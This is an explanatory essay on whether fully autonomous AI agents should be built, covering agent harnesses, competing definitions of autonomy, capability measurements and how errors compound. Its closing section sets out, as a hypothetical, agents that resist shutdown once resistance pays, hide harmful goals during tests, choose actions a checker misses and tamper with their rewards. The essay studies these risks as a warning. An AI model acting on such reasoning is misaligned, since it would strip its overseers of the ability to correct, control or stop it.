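# Whether fully autonomous AI agents should be built at all

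## The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents, and who has to decide on it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take a goal from a person, plan steps towards it and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a payment account. An agent is fully autonomous when no person keeps effective control over its actions. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because the risk of harm grows as people hand over control and there may be nobody to hold responsible for it. Their opponents reply that agents are most useful when they can work fast and alone, and that human supervision is often a formality.

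### How an agent works

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or send money. An ordinary program around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or a harness, takes those actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a small job to describe the harness inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The scaffold combines this request with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a note on which folders the agent may write to, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. Here, it requests a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the earlier text and sends everything back to the model, which might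 next request to write a diagram into the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request. The scaffold then stops, and the user has control again. Bolin notes that one such run can contain hundreds of tool requests.

The model only produces requests, so whether a person is involved depends on the scaffold, or harness, that carries them out. Florida Atlantic University's teaching page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* lists permissions among the things a harness controls. The harness runs some actions without asking, requires human approval for others, and refuses the rest. It also controls which tools the agent has, so an agent with no tool for writing files cannot write them.

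People can intervene before, during and after an agent's run. Before it, somebody chooses the goal, the tools and the limits. During it, the scaffold can hold each request until somebody approves it, or somebody can watch the requests and stop them if necessary. Afterwards, somebody can check the result, but this helps only if the result can still be undone. Leaving people out takes little engineering, since a programmer only has to set every action to run without prompting anyone and have a timer start the loop.

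Claims that an agent has a person in the loop are worth checking closely. Codex runs its own commands inside a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network. Bolin explains that the sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. An agent may therefore need permission to delete a file but not to send an email, depending on who wrote each tool.

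### The proposal and the replies to it

The best-known statement of the proposal is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. They published it in February 2025 and revised it that October. The paper argues that the risks to people increase as users cede more control to an agent, and that developers should therefore not build systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", because such systems could override human control. The researchers recommend semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, and find no clear benefit in going further.

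The main argument for building fully autonomous agents is that their value comes from their autonomy. They can work round the clock, at machine speed, in as many copies as the work needs, and each human check reduces these advantages. A second argument is that the person checking often lacks the time or information to change anything, so little is lost by removing the check. Some opponents of the proposal also expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, and some hold that it would be fully autonomous by its nature. Mitchell and colleagues describe this view and reply that people should keep some control over such a system too.

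Other authors also oppose full autonomy, though their claims differ. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) is as categorical in its title as the Hugging Face paper by Mitchell and colleagues. In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real settings "at this stage of development". They argue that language models make things up, that agents misread vague instructions, and that the law does not settle whether the developer or the deployer is responsible for a mistake. Better models and a new statute could in principle remove all of those objections. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, want people to keep some control however capable the system becomes. Technical progress therefore weakens the argument of Zou, Huang and colleagues but leaves much of Mitchell and colleagues' argument intact, so how far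 it should change the mind of someone who opposes full autonomy depends on which argument they accept.

The companies that build the most capable agents do not necessarily ask for full autonomy either. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, on the grounds that it would make advanced AI cheaper, speed up safety work and improve defences against dangerous agents. The system is meant to work "under human supervision", and people at the company still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a model. Much of the disagreement is about whether such supervision would amount to control once the agents do most of the work.

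### Why the question became pressing

When the Hugging Face paper appeared, companies had only just begun to sell agents, and agents could finish only short tasks alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the change using time horizons. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

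In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

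A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. It does not directly show how long an agent can safely run unattended, and METR warns against reading it that way. METR's original tasks are self-contained jobs, mostly in software, that a computer can mark. Results are weaker on work that calls for judgement. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two strongest on its own index, tasks from its staff's real work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

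OpenAI's figures from its own offices show both the speed of the change and how much is still missing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates for research tasks that agents completed with no human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

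The share roughly doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones, but agents still failed to finish most of both kinds without help. The investor Ramez Naam, whose calculation Faisal reports, used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real assignment can be for an agent to succeed four times in five. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, far short of a working week. The gap comes partly from the stricter success rate and partly from the difference between a tidy test and an ordinary office task.

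These results are compatible, since agents now often complete long jobs with a checkable answer but still fail at many short ones with loose instructions. This combination complicates the question of control. People end up supervising an agent that mostly fails, even if nobody planned to, because somebody has to repair its work. Once the agent succeeds often enough to be left alone, supervision becomes an expense that a manager can cut. Agents also make more tool requests between human checks on longer tasks, so they can move towards full autonomy without anyone deciding that they should. Several incidents in 2026 added to the worry.

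### Four questions and the people who face them

The word "should" in the proposal hides at least four decisions, and different people make them.

- Whether to build the agent. The developer decides this. The developer may be a company that trains its own models, or one programmer who writes a scaffold around somebody else's.
- Whether to release it. This is also the developer's decision, but a separate one. A company can build an agent, study it on a closed network and never let a customer near it.
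- Whether to deploy it in a given job. The firm that wants the work done decides, and the answer can change with the job. An agent fit to sort a photo archive may be unfit to order medicines.
- Whether to permit it by law. Legislators decide what the rules are, and regulators decide how the rules apply to a particular industry or product.

People tend to carry an argument from one of these questions to another where it is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent with access to someone's bank account, so that it can shop for them, could drain the account. That is a strong reason to think hard before giving an agent such access, but a weaker reason never to build the agent, which could do other work without it. Their concern that an agent might write code to get around its limits, however, applies even inside the developer's own laboratory, before any question of release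 or deployment.

A legislator may think a use of agents foolish but leave it legal if the firm that chooses it bears the loss, or forbid a profitable use because the losses would fall on strangers. The claim that a use would be a mistake for those who choose it and the claim that it should be illegal therefore need separate arguments. The claim that a ban would work also needs its own argument, because agents are easy to assemble.

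In an invented example, a firm makes 200 payments a day to its suppliers, averaging 500 euros each, and is considering whether to let an AI agent make them. The agent would read each invoice, compare it with the order and the delivery record, and send the payment instruction to the bank without anyone reviewing or approving it first. The payments total 100,000 euros a day, or about 25 million over a year of 250 working days.

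The company that sells the agent has already decided to build and release it, perhaps with an approval step that customers can switch off. The firm's finance director has to decide whether to switch off that step for this job. A financial regulator or a legislature may have a view on whether any firm should be allowed to switch it off.

The published measurements of agents are of little use to the finance director. METR reports time horizons for success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, and explains that a figure for 99 per cent would need many more tasks, and very short ones. An agent that handled 99 per cent of these payments correctly would still get two wrong every working day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the errors. A duplicate payment to a regular supplier can usually be recovered, but a payment to a fraudster who has sent a convincing invoice may not be.

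It is also unclear whether this agent is fully autonomous. No person sees a payment before it goes out, but the agent writes no code and has one narrow job, so it would fall a step short of the top of the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use. Anyone with a decision to make therefore first needs to settle which systems the proposal covers. They then need to estimate how risk grows as people give up control, and check that estimate against incidents and experiments. Next, they need to find out who could answer for what the agent does, and whether a human overseer would change any outcome, because an approval step that stops nothing is useless. Only then can they weigh the value of autonomy against the cost of human review. Work that no human can supervise needs separate treatment, as do decisions that should perhaps stay with people however well machines perform. The remaining tasks are to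 choose a stopping point, to judge the plans and pauses that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have announced for themselves, and to find somebody who can enforce a limit. The long campaign to ban autonomous weapons offers a precedent to learn from on enforcement.

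## Settling which systems count as fully autonomous

Whether the proposal covers the payments agent depends on the definition of full autonomy, and opponents of full autonomy don't agree on one. Even the word "agent" has no standard meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, a system that accomplishes tasks independently for its user, with Anthropic's, a system in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. Some definitions of full autonomy require that humans lack control over the code the agent runs, others over the goals it pursues, and others over a run in progress. Definitions based on long-term planning, or on autonomy combined with generality and intelligence, matter more for choosing a stopping point.

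### Freedom to write code

Mitchell and colleagues grade a system on five levels, according to how much of its behaviour the language model decides. They give a code pattern for each level, in which "llm" stands for the model.

| Level | What the model does | Code pattern | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | People |
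| Router | Chooses between paths that a developer wrote | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | People decide how functions work, the system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and its inputs | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | People decide what the functions do, the system decides how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | People decide which functions exist, the system decides which to run, when and how |
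| Fully autonomous agent | Creates new code and runs it | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | The system |

The researchers count only systems above the fourth level as fully autonomous, for a security reason. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code the agent can reach, so they can, for instance, stop it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can open security holes that no developer foresaw.

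The pattern for the top level still contains a user's request, so a person may well have set the goal. The pattern also doesn't show whether anyone reads the code before it runs, so it fits both an agent that waits for a programmer to approve each script and one that runs all night alone. The paper's stated position is narrower than its table, because it covers only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints".

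### Freedom to choose goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* uses three levels from Zeigler's 1990 design for intelligent control systems. A first-level system achieves objectives it is given, a second-level system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a third-level system develops its own objectives. The paper calls a system fully autonomous when it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. This definition is close to the philosophical sense of "autonomous", whose Greek root means giving oneself the law. The paper prefers Zeigler's scale to a six-level one for driverless vehicles partly because the vehicle scale doesn't cover machines that develop their own objectives.

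It is hard to say when an objective is the system's own, because any agent that plans must set itself smaller goals to reach the one it was given. If a user tells an agent to make money, the user has set the objective, but the agent makes nearly all the important choices, including the line of business, the customers and the methods. The one-line descriptions of the three levels leave open whether such an agent belongs at the second or the third.

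### Absence of a person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by what the agent's user does. In their example, the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and the user always asks for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At the first level the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for search terms or a summary. At the second the user is a collaborator, who divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. At the third the user is a consultant, who can comment and ask for changes but may have no means of taking over. At the fourth the user is an approver, who steps in only when the agent needs a password or permission for a consequential step. At the fifth the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch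 but cannot steer the agent.

The agent is equally capable in all five cases, so the developer chooses how autonomous it is. On this scale, an agent that can use only a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, which is awkward for anyone worried about human control. An agent that sends all its risky steps to a second AI for approval is at the fourth level, one short of full autonomy, even though no person is involved.

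*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and traces them to an earlier ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely. A level number means little unless the scale is named. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, and places them at level two on Mirsky's zero-to-five scale. They fall short of level three because they cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them and hand it to a person. Mirsky's scale therefore treats knowing when to hand over as a sign of more autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues consider an agent less autonomous if it turns to its user more often.

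### Four systems under each definition

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a faulty program to repair. In the first case, the agent works on a sealed test machine with no network, and a programmer approves each command. In the second, the developer connects the same agent to the internet and switches off the approvals. A third case is the payments agent described earlier, with its approval step off. A fourth is a rover that drives to a spot on Mars picked by scientists on Earth. Because radio signals take minutes to arrive, the rover chooses its own route, using software its engineers wrote.

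| System | Creates and runs new code (Mitchell and colleagues, table) | Does so beyond predefined constraints (same paper, stated position) | Develops its own objectives without oversight (*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*) | User can only watch or switch off (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, sealed | Yes | No, while the seal holds | No | No |
| Coding agent, open | Yes | Probably, depending on what limits remain | No | Yes |
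| Payments agent | No | No | No | Yes, if it never refers a payment to anyone |
| Planetary rover | No | No | No | Only between transmissions |

No two columns give the same results. Opening up the coding agent is the change that would worry most people, but it doesn't change the result in the first column. The payments agent doesn't count as fully autonomous under either version of the code test, even though nobody can stop a bad payment before it is sent. A ban based on the goal test would allow all four systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* also raises concerns below the third level. It considers lethal autonomous weapons at the second level enough to threaten humanity's existence if they lack responsible oversight.

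The rover is a useful check because hardly anyone objects to it. The same paper cites NASA's definition of autonomy as the ability to function independently to achieve goals, which all four systems have to some degree. Whether the rover counts as fully autonomous can also depend on the period considered, because nobody can steer it during a drive, but its operators can send a new plan the next day.

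People who define full autonomy differently can easily argue about different systems without noticing. The view that full autonomy has no clear benefit is easy to accept if a fully autonomous agent is one that picks its own purposes, but much harder to accept if it is one that writes and runs code, since programmers benefit from such agents every day.

### Whether the code test catches ordinary coding agents

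Read literally, the top level of the table does describe everyday programming tools. In the Codex example earlier, the model outputs a command and the scaffold runs it. Formally this is a tool call, since OpenAI wrote the function that runs commands and the model only supplies the input. But that input is code, and it can be a whole program. Once an agent has a general command tool, the third and fourth levels can no longer be distinguished from the fifth.

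The objection applies most strongly to software from the researchers' own employer, Hugging Face, which publishes smolagents, a free library for building agents. *What are agents?*, part of the library's documentation, contains nearly the same table. The table's top rank includes "Code Agents", where Mitchell and colleagues put the fully autonomous agent. Hugging Face recommends code agents on the grounds that code lets a model combine several actions in one step and store their results, which is harder with a plain list of tool names and inputs.

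This counts against the definition, though it does not show that the researchers are wrong, since they are free to oppose what their employer distributes. Mitchell and colleagues introduced their levels partly to isolate full autonomy as especially problematic. But the fully autonomous level includes a code agent doing one of the sample jobs in the smolagents documentation, finding the hundredth Fibonacci number, so the level does not isolate dangerous systems.

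A definition based on the user's role also covers products already on sale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five user roles to 30 products available at the end of 2025 and placed browser agents at the fourth and fifth levels. Users of one of these, Perplexity's Comet, could not easily step in once they had sent a request. The business agents that customers build with HubSpot's Breeze reached the fifth level when a change in a database triggered them. Much of these agents' work is routine, such as updating customer records, and few people would want to forbid it. Either definition might serve for a duty to register agents, but both are too broad for a ban.

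### What a predefined constraint has to do

Mitchell and colleagues can reply that they object only to code that goes beyond predefined constraints, and smolagents has constraints. Its built-in interpreter, the component that runs the agent's code, executes each script one elementary operation at a time. It blocks any software package that is not on an approved list, and it stops endless loops. An early edition of Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* stated that the interpreter would perform only "pre-defined" operations, nearly the same word that Mitchell and colleagues use.

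The reply works only if there is a standard for which constraints count. Every program has some limit, even if it is only disk space. If any limit is enough for an exemption, no real system is fully autonomous and the proposal forbids nothing.

In smolagents, the user writes the list of approved packages. The user is also in a hurry to get the job done, and can lengthen the list if it is inconvenient, much as users can switch off approvals. The list also limits operations rather than their effects. In the documentation for version 1.13.0, Hugging Face called the interpreter "certainly not watertight" and gave the example of an agent that uses an approved, harmless image-editing package to save thousands of pictures, which can fill the disk without breaking any rules.

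Hugging Face has also changed its account of how strong the constraint is. *Python code executors*, in the documentation for version 1.25.0, presented the interpreter as suitable for running untrusted code. For version 1.26.0, Hugging Face instead warned that the interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and told users to run untrusted code on an isolated remote machine. An inspector who relied on the documentation would have stopped accepting the constraint after that change.

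Isolation is stronger, but it may mainly protect the user rather than other people the agent affects. Hugging Face's example of an isolated agent in the early edition includes a tool for visiting web pages. Isolation keeps the user's files safe but does much less to protect the owners of the websites the agent visits.

A constraint should therefore count only if people fixed it before the run, the agent's code cannot alter it, and it blocks the harm in question. The firm that deploys the agent is usually best placed to define the constraint because it knows the job, but something outside the agent should enforce it. For the payments agent, the bank could refuse any payment above 2,000 euros or to an account that is not already on file. The bank would then block a payment to a fraudster's new account even if the invoice fooled the agent, but it would still allow a small duplicate payment to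 a regular supplier.

Somebody other than the developer should also check that the constraint works. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for this. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it never exceeds a given level of autonomy. The body would test the agent and certify a maximum level for one set of tools in one environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed. At present, outsiders often have little information. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 products they examined, though some of the others may have had it undocumented.

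Even a well-constrained agent can run without a person in charge. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for use at ExxonMobil, the oil company, that rates what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. At the highest permitted level, called "mind off", people set policies and boundaries beforehand, and the agent then makes and carries out decisions without intervention. Such an agent is not fully autonomous by the wording of Mitchell and colleagues, because it stays within predefined boundaries, but it very nearly is if autonomy is judged by the user's role.

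Both tests are incomplete because people can keep effective control either through a limit that holds when nobody is watching or through a person who can step in before the harm is done. An agent is fully autonomous when neither is in place. The ability to write code or set goals makes it harder to set limits that hold, so it is a warning sign of full autonomy rather than the definition.

### A checklist for a proposed system

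In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose assessing autonomy by inspecting an agent's code, which avoids the cost and danger of running the agent. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact. Code inspection suits the questions below about tools and limits, but the question about people also requires observing the agent at work.

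1. What exactly is the system, and over what period? List the model, tools, accounts, network access and approval settings. One product can sit at several levels, so a brand name is not enough, and a new tool means starting again.
2. Can the agent write and run code, including through a general command tool? If so, assume that it can do anything its account and network connection allow, whatever its list of tools suggests.
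3. Who chose the goal, and how much does the goal leave open? "Pay the invoices that match an order" settles far more than "make money".
4. Which limits would hold if the agent worked against them? Leave out any limit that exists only as an instruction to the model, and any that the agent or a hurried user could change.
5. Do those limits block the worst harm the agent could do in this job, to strangers as well as to the user?
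6. Can a named person see what the agent is doing and stop or correct it before that harm becomes irreversible? Approval by another AI system does not count, and nor does an off-switch that nobody would have reason to press in time.

The system is fully autonomous for that job if the answers to the fifth and sixth questions are both no. The sealed coding agent is not fully autonomous, but the open one is unless some other limit remains. The payments agent is fully autonomous if its only limit is the account balance. It becomes semi-autonomous once the bank enforces a cap and a list of payees that limit the worst possible loss to an amount the firm can afford.

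## Estimating how risk grows as people give up control

A cap and a list of payees limit how much the payments agent can lose, but they don't show how likely a loss is, or how much more likely it becomes once nobody approves the payments. Mitchell and colleagues argue from a survey of the values at stake that risk grows as people give up control. Two other ways to estimate the risk are to look at how small errors accumulate and at what an agent with a goal would gain by avoiding correction.

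### The survey of 14 values

Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about what agents are, what they can do and what good or harm they might bring. The statements came from research, product marketing, industry surveys, news articles and case studies of agents in use. They picked out the recurring selling points and settled on 14 values for which this material described a benefit, a risk or both. They then considered what would change for each value as a system moved up their five levels.

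They distinguish three patterns. Some risks come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy, while others grow as autonomy increases. For some values, more autonomy can bring both more benefit and more risk. Several values combine a risk inherited from the model with one of the other patterns.

| Pattern in the main text | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk grows with autonomy | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
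| Risk comes from the model and grows with autonomy | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Benefit and risk can both grow | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Risk comes from the model, and benefit and risk can both grow | Equity, sustainability |

Agents inherit the risk of inaccuracy from language models, and that risk can grow as agents take more steps on their own. Language models produce false statements that look correct, but a person who reads a single answer can check it. If an agent uses a false statement to choose a tool, and the tool's output to choose the next step, the original mistake affects everything that follows. Accuracy also determines whether an agent is efficient. An accurate agent saves its user time, but tracing an inaccurate agent's errors back through a long chain of steps can take hours.

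Nine of the 14 values fall in the first two rows, but that count is uncertain. A table in the paper's appendix also lists nine values for which risk grows, with equity in place of humanlikeness. The text on humanlikeness doesn't explain why the risk should grow, and notes that even the simplest systems can seem unsettlingly human.

The researchers give safety the most weight because a failure can cost lives and lead to other harms. In their example, an outsider hijacks an agent and tells it to send out confidential information. The outsider can then use the information to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more people to attack. Misplaced trust makes this worse, since people are more likely to believe a system's errors if it is usually right.

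The paper concludes that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. However, its appendix lists benefits for such agents, including complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. The conclusion makes sense only as a judgement that these benefits do not clearly outweigh the harms, or that agents under some human control could provide most of them. The researchers do not measure the benefits or the harms, so a reader who expects larger benefits can accept their list of risks and still reject the conclusion.

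### The false alarm of 1980

Mitchell and colleagues end with a historical warning. In 1980, they write, computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the mistake was found only because people compared different warning systems. But the article they cite (UPI, 2019) gives that figure for an earlier false alarm, on 9 November 1979, when data from a military exercise reached the live warning system.

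Records from the time nevertheless support the date in the paper. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defence secretary to President Carter, describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, showed two missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020. Crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for the warning system, reported no attack, because its satellites and radars had detected nothing. A similar alarm followed on 6 June.

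Historians' accounts also mix up the two years. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, once received a night-time call about 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to a Senate committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the June alarms to a faulty circuit. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts test messages that normally reported zero missiles, and the fault turned some of the zeros into twos. Staff recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

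The episode is good evidence for human checks, at least where people have a second source of information to compare with the first. An automatic safeguard did worse, as a program that engineers installed after 3 June to stop the error recurring failed to prevent the alarm three days later. But the episode is weak evidence about what happens when people give up control, because nobody had done so. Hart and Goldwater stress that only trained staff could order a response, and they deny that the country came close to nuclear war. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, is less confident and argues that officers might have launched bombers, or done worse, if the alarm had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

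### How small errors add up

Mitchell and colleagues warn of cascading errors but do not put numbers on them. A simple formula gives a first estimate. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability *e*, and a run succeeds only if every step is right. Each step is right with probability 1 − *e*, so a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error about 37 per cent of the time. A check that catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors lowers the error rate from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*). If it catches and repairs 80 per cent, the rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the agent completes 100 steps without an uncorrected error about 82 per cent of the time.

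| Errors per step | Steps | Clean runs, no check | Clean runs, check repairs 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 1% | 300 | 5% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 74% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 82% |

Giving up control here means removing the check. Over a run of 100 steps, this lowers the chance of success by 45 percentage points when the agent errs at 1 per cent of steps, but by only eight when it errs at 0.1 per cent. Better models therefore make supervision look less necessary. But if people respond by giving the better model jobs ten times as long, as in the last row, the figures return to those in the first row and the check matters as much as before.

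The formula is too pessimistic in treating every error as fatal to the run, because agents often notice a failed command and try something else. It also assumes that errors are independent. An agent with the same average error rate of 1 per cent per step could instead work perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and get every step wrong in the other. Correlated errors like these can make an agent look safer in ordinary use than its worst run would suggest. The right-hand column also assumes that the checker is equally good at every step and never introduces a mistake, which is optimistic for a tired person on the 300th approval.

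The formula also works better for jobs in which each step depends on the one before, such as writing a program. The payments agent's 200 daily payments are mostly separate, and a wrong payment to one supplier does not spoil the next. An approver who catches 80 per cent of the errors would cut wrong payments from two a day to two a week. The firm would have little reason to care that the agent rarely gets through a day without an error.

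### Whether longer tasks are riskier per minute

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's measurements in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

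The model also predicts that the horizon shrinks when the user needs more reliability, to about a third of its 50 per cent length for 80 per cent success and about a seventieth for 99 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 80 per cent horizons were generally a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50 per cent horizons, a steeper drop than a constant rate predicts.

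Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, in which a parameter *k* describes how the failure rate changes over a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

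For a given 50 per cent horizon, a lower *k* means an agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon and less often on shorter ones. On a task four times as long as the horizon, it succeeds about 6 per cent of the time if the failure rate is constant and about 20 per cent if *k* is 0.6. For GPT-5, whose horizon is two hours and 17 minutes, a constant rate implies 99 per cent success on tasks of up to two minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 lowers that limit to about seven seconds. Ord also warns that the curve METR uses, which fits the data slightly better, gives 99 per cent horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. The data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

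Even the finding that an agent's failure rate falls during a task is now in doubt. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. If the failure rate is constant within each task but higher on hard ones, the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, and its successes on long tasks come mostly from easy ones. The combined success rate then declines more and more slowly as tasks get longer, although the agent never becomes more reliable within any task.

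Zhao used repeated attempts at the same task to separate the two explanations. For the five frontier models in METR's original data set, the results are evidence against a failure rate that stays constant or falls. In the newer data set, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that keeps going, which the data cannot confirm. METR (2026) reported that its tasks were becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes the estimates more sensitive to the method. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

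It therefore remains unknown whether the tenth hour of an unattended run is more or less dangerous than the first. The data support only the weaker claim that agents fail more often on longer tasks. Most of these failures, such as a program that doesn't work on a test machine, are harmless in themselves. To estimate risk from a failure rate, a decision-maker also has to know what the agent can damage when it fails.

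### Why an agent might gain from avoiding correction

So far the danger has come from mistakes, which better models should make less often. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that gets stronger as models improve. It warns that the people responsible for an AI system could lose control of it, meaning they could no longer direct, correct or stop it.

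The argument starts with the difficulty of giving an agent exactly the goal its developers intend. Developers may describe the goal badly, because nobody can list every unacceptable way of reaching it. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct description. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

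Some intermediate aims help with almost any goal. An agent that people have switched off cannot finish its task, so staying switched on is useful whether the task is curing a disease or selling shoes. More money, computing power and influence are also widely useful. Philosophers and AI researchers call these instrumental goals. An agent could therefore come to resist shutdown even if it has no hostility to people and nobody told it to preserve itself.

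A hypothetical example shows when an agent would do better by resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 90 per cent of the runs in which it stays on, and people switch it off in 20 per cent of runs. If it never resists, it succeeds in 72 per cent of runs. If it instead tries to disable the off-switch at the start of every run, and people shut it down whenever the attempt fails, it does better than 72 per cent only if the attempt works more than 80 per cent of the time. An agent that chose the better option would therefore accept correction below that threshold and resist it above, even with the same goal.

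Bengio and colleagues draw the same conclusion without the numbers. A weak agent with a harmful goal does best by hiding it, so good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how a stronger version would behave. This also undermines the formula for compounding errors. A check can catch a steady 80 per cent of random mistakes, but an agent avoiding detection would choose the actions the check misses.

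Bengio and colleagues add a more specific route, reward tampering. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the agent's actions and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. An agent that understood this process might find it could get the highest score by taking over the scoring. They compare it to a bear that performs tricks for fish until it is strong enough to take the fish. To keep its scores high, the agent would also have to stop people from interfering.

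Bengio and colleagues expect a loss of control to become both more likely and more severe as an agent gains capability, computing power and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. Internet access adds many affordances, since a person can now run an organisation almost entirely online. They do not estimate a probability. They point out that aviation regulators can require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, while nobody can yet measure AI risk with similar precision. Because the harm could extend to human extinction, they argue for caution before anyone builds such agents, and propose developing AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

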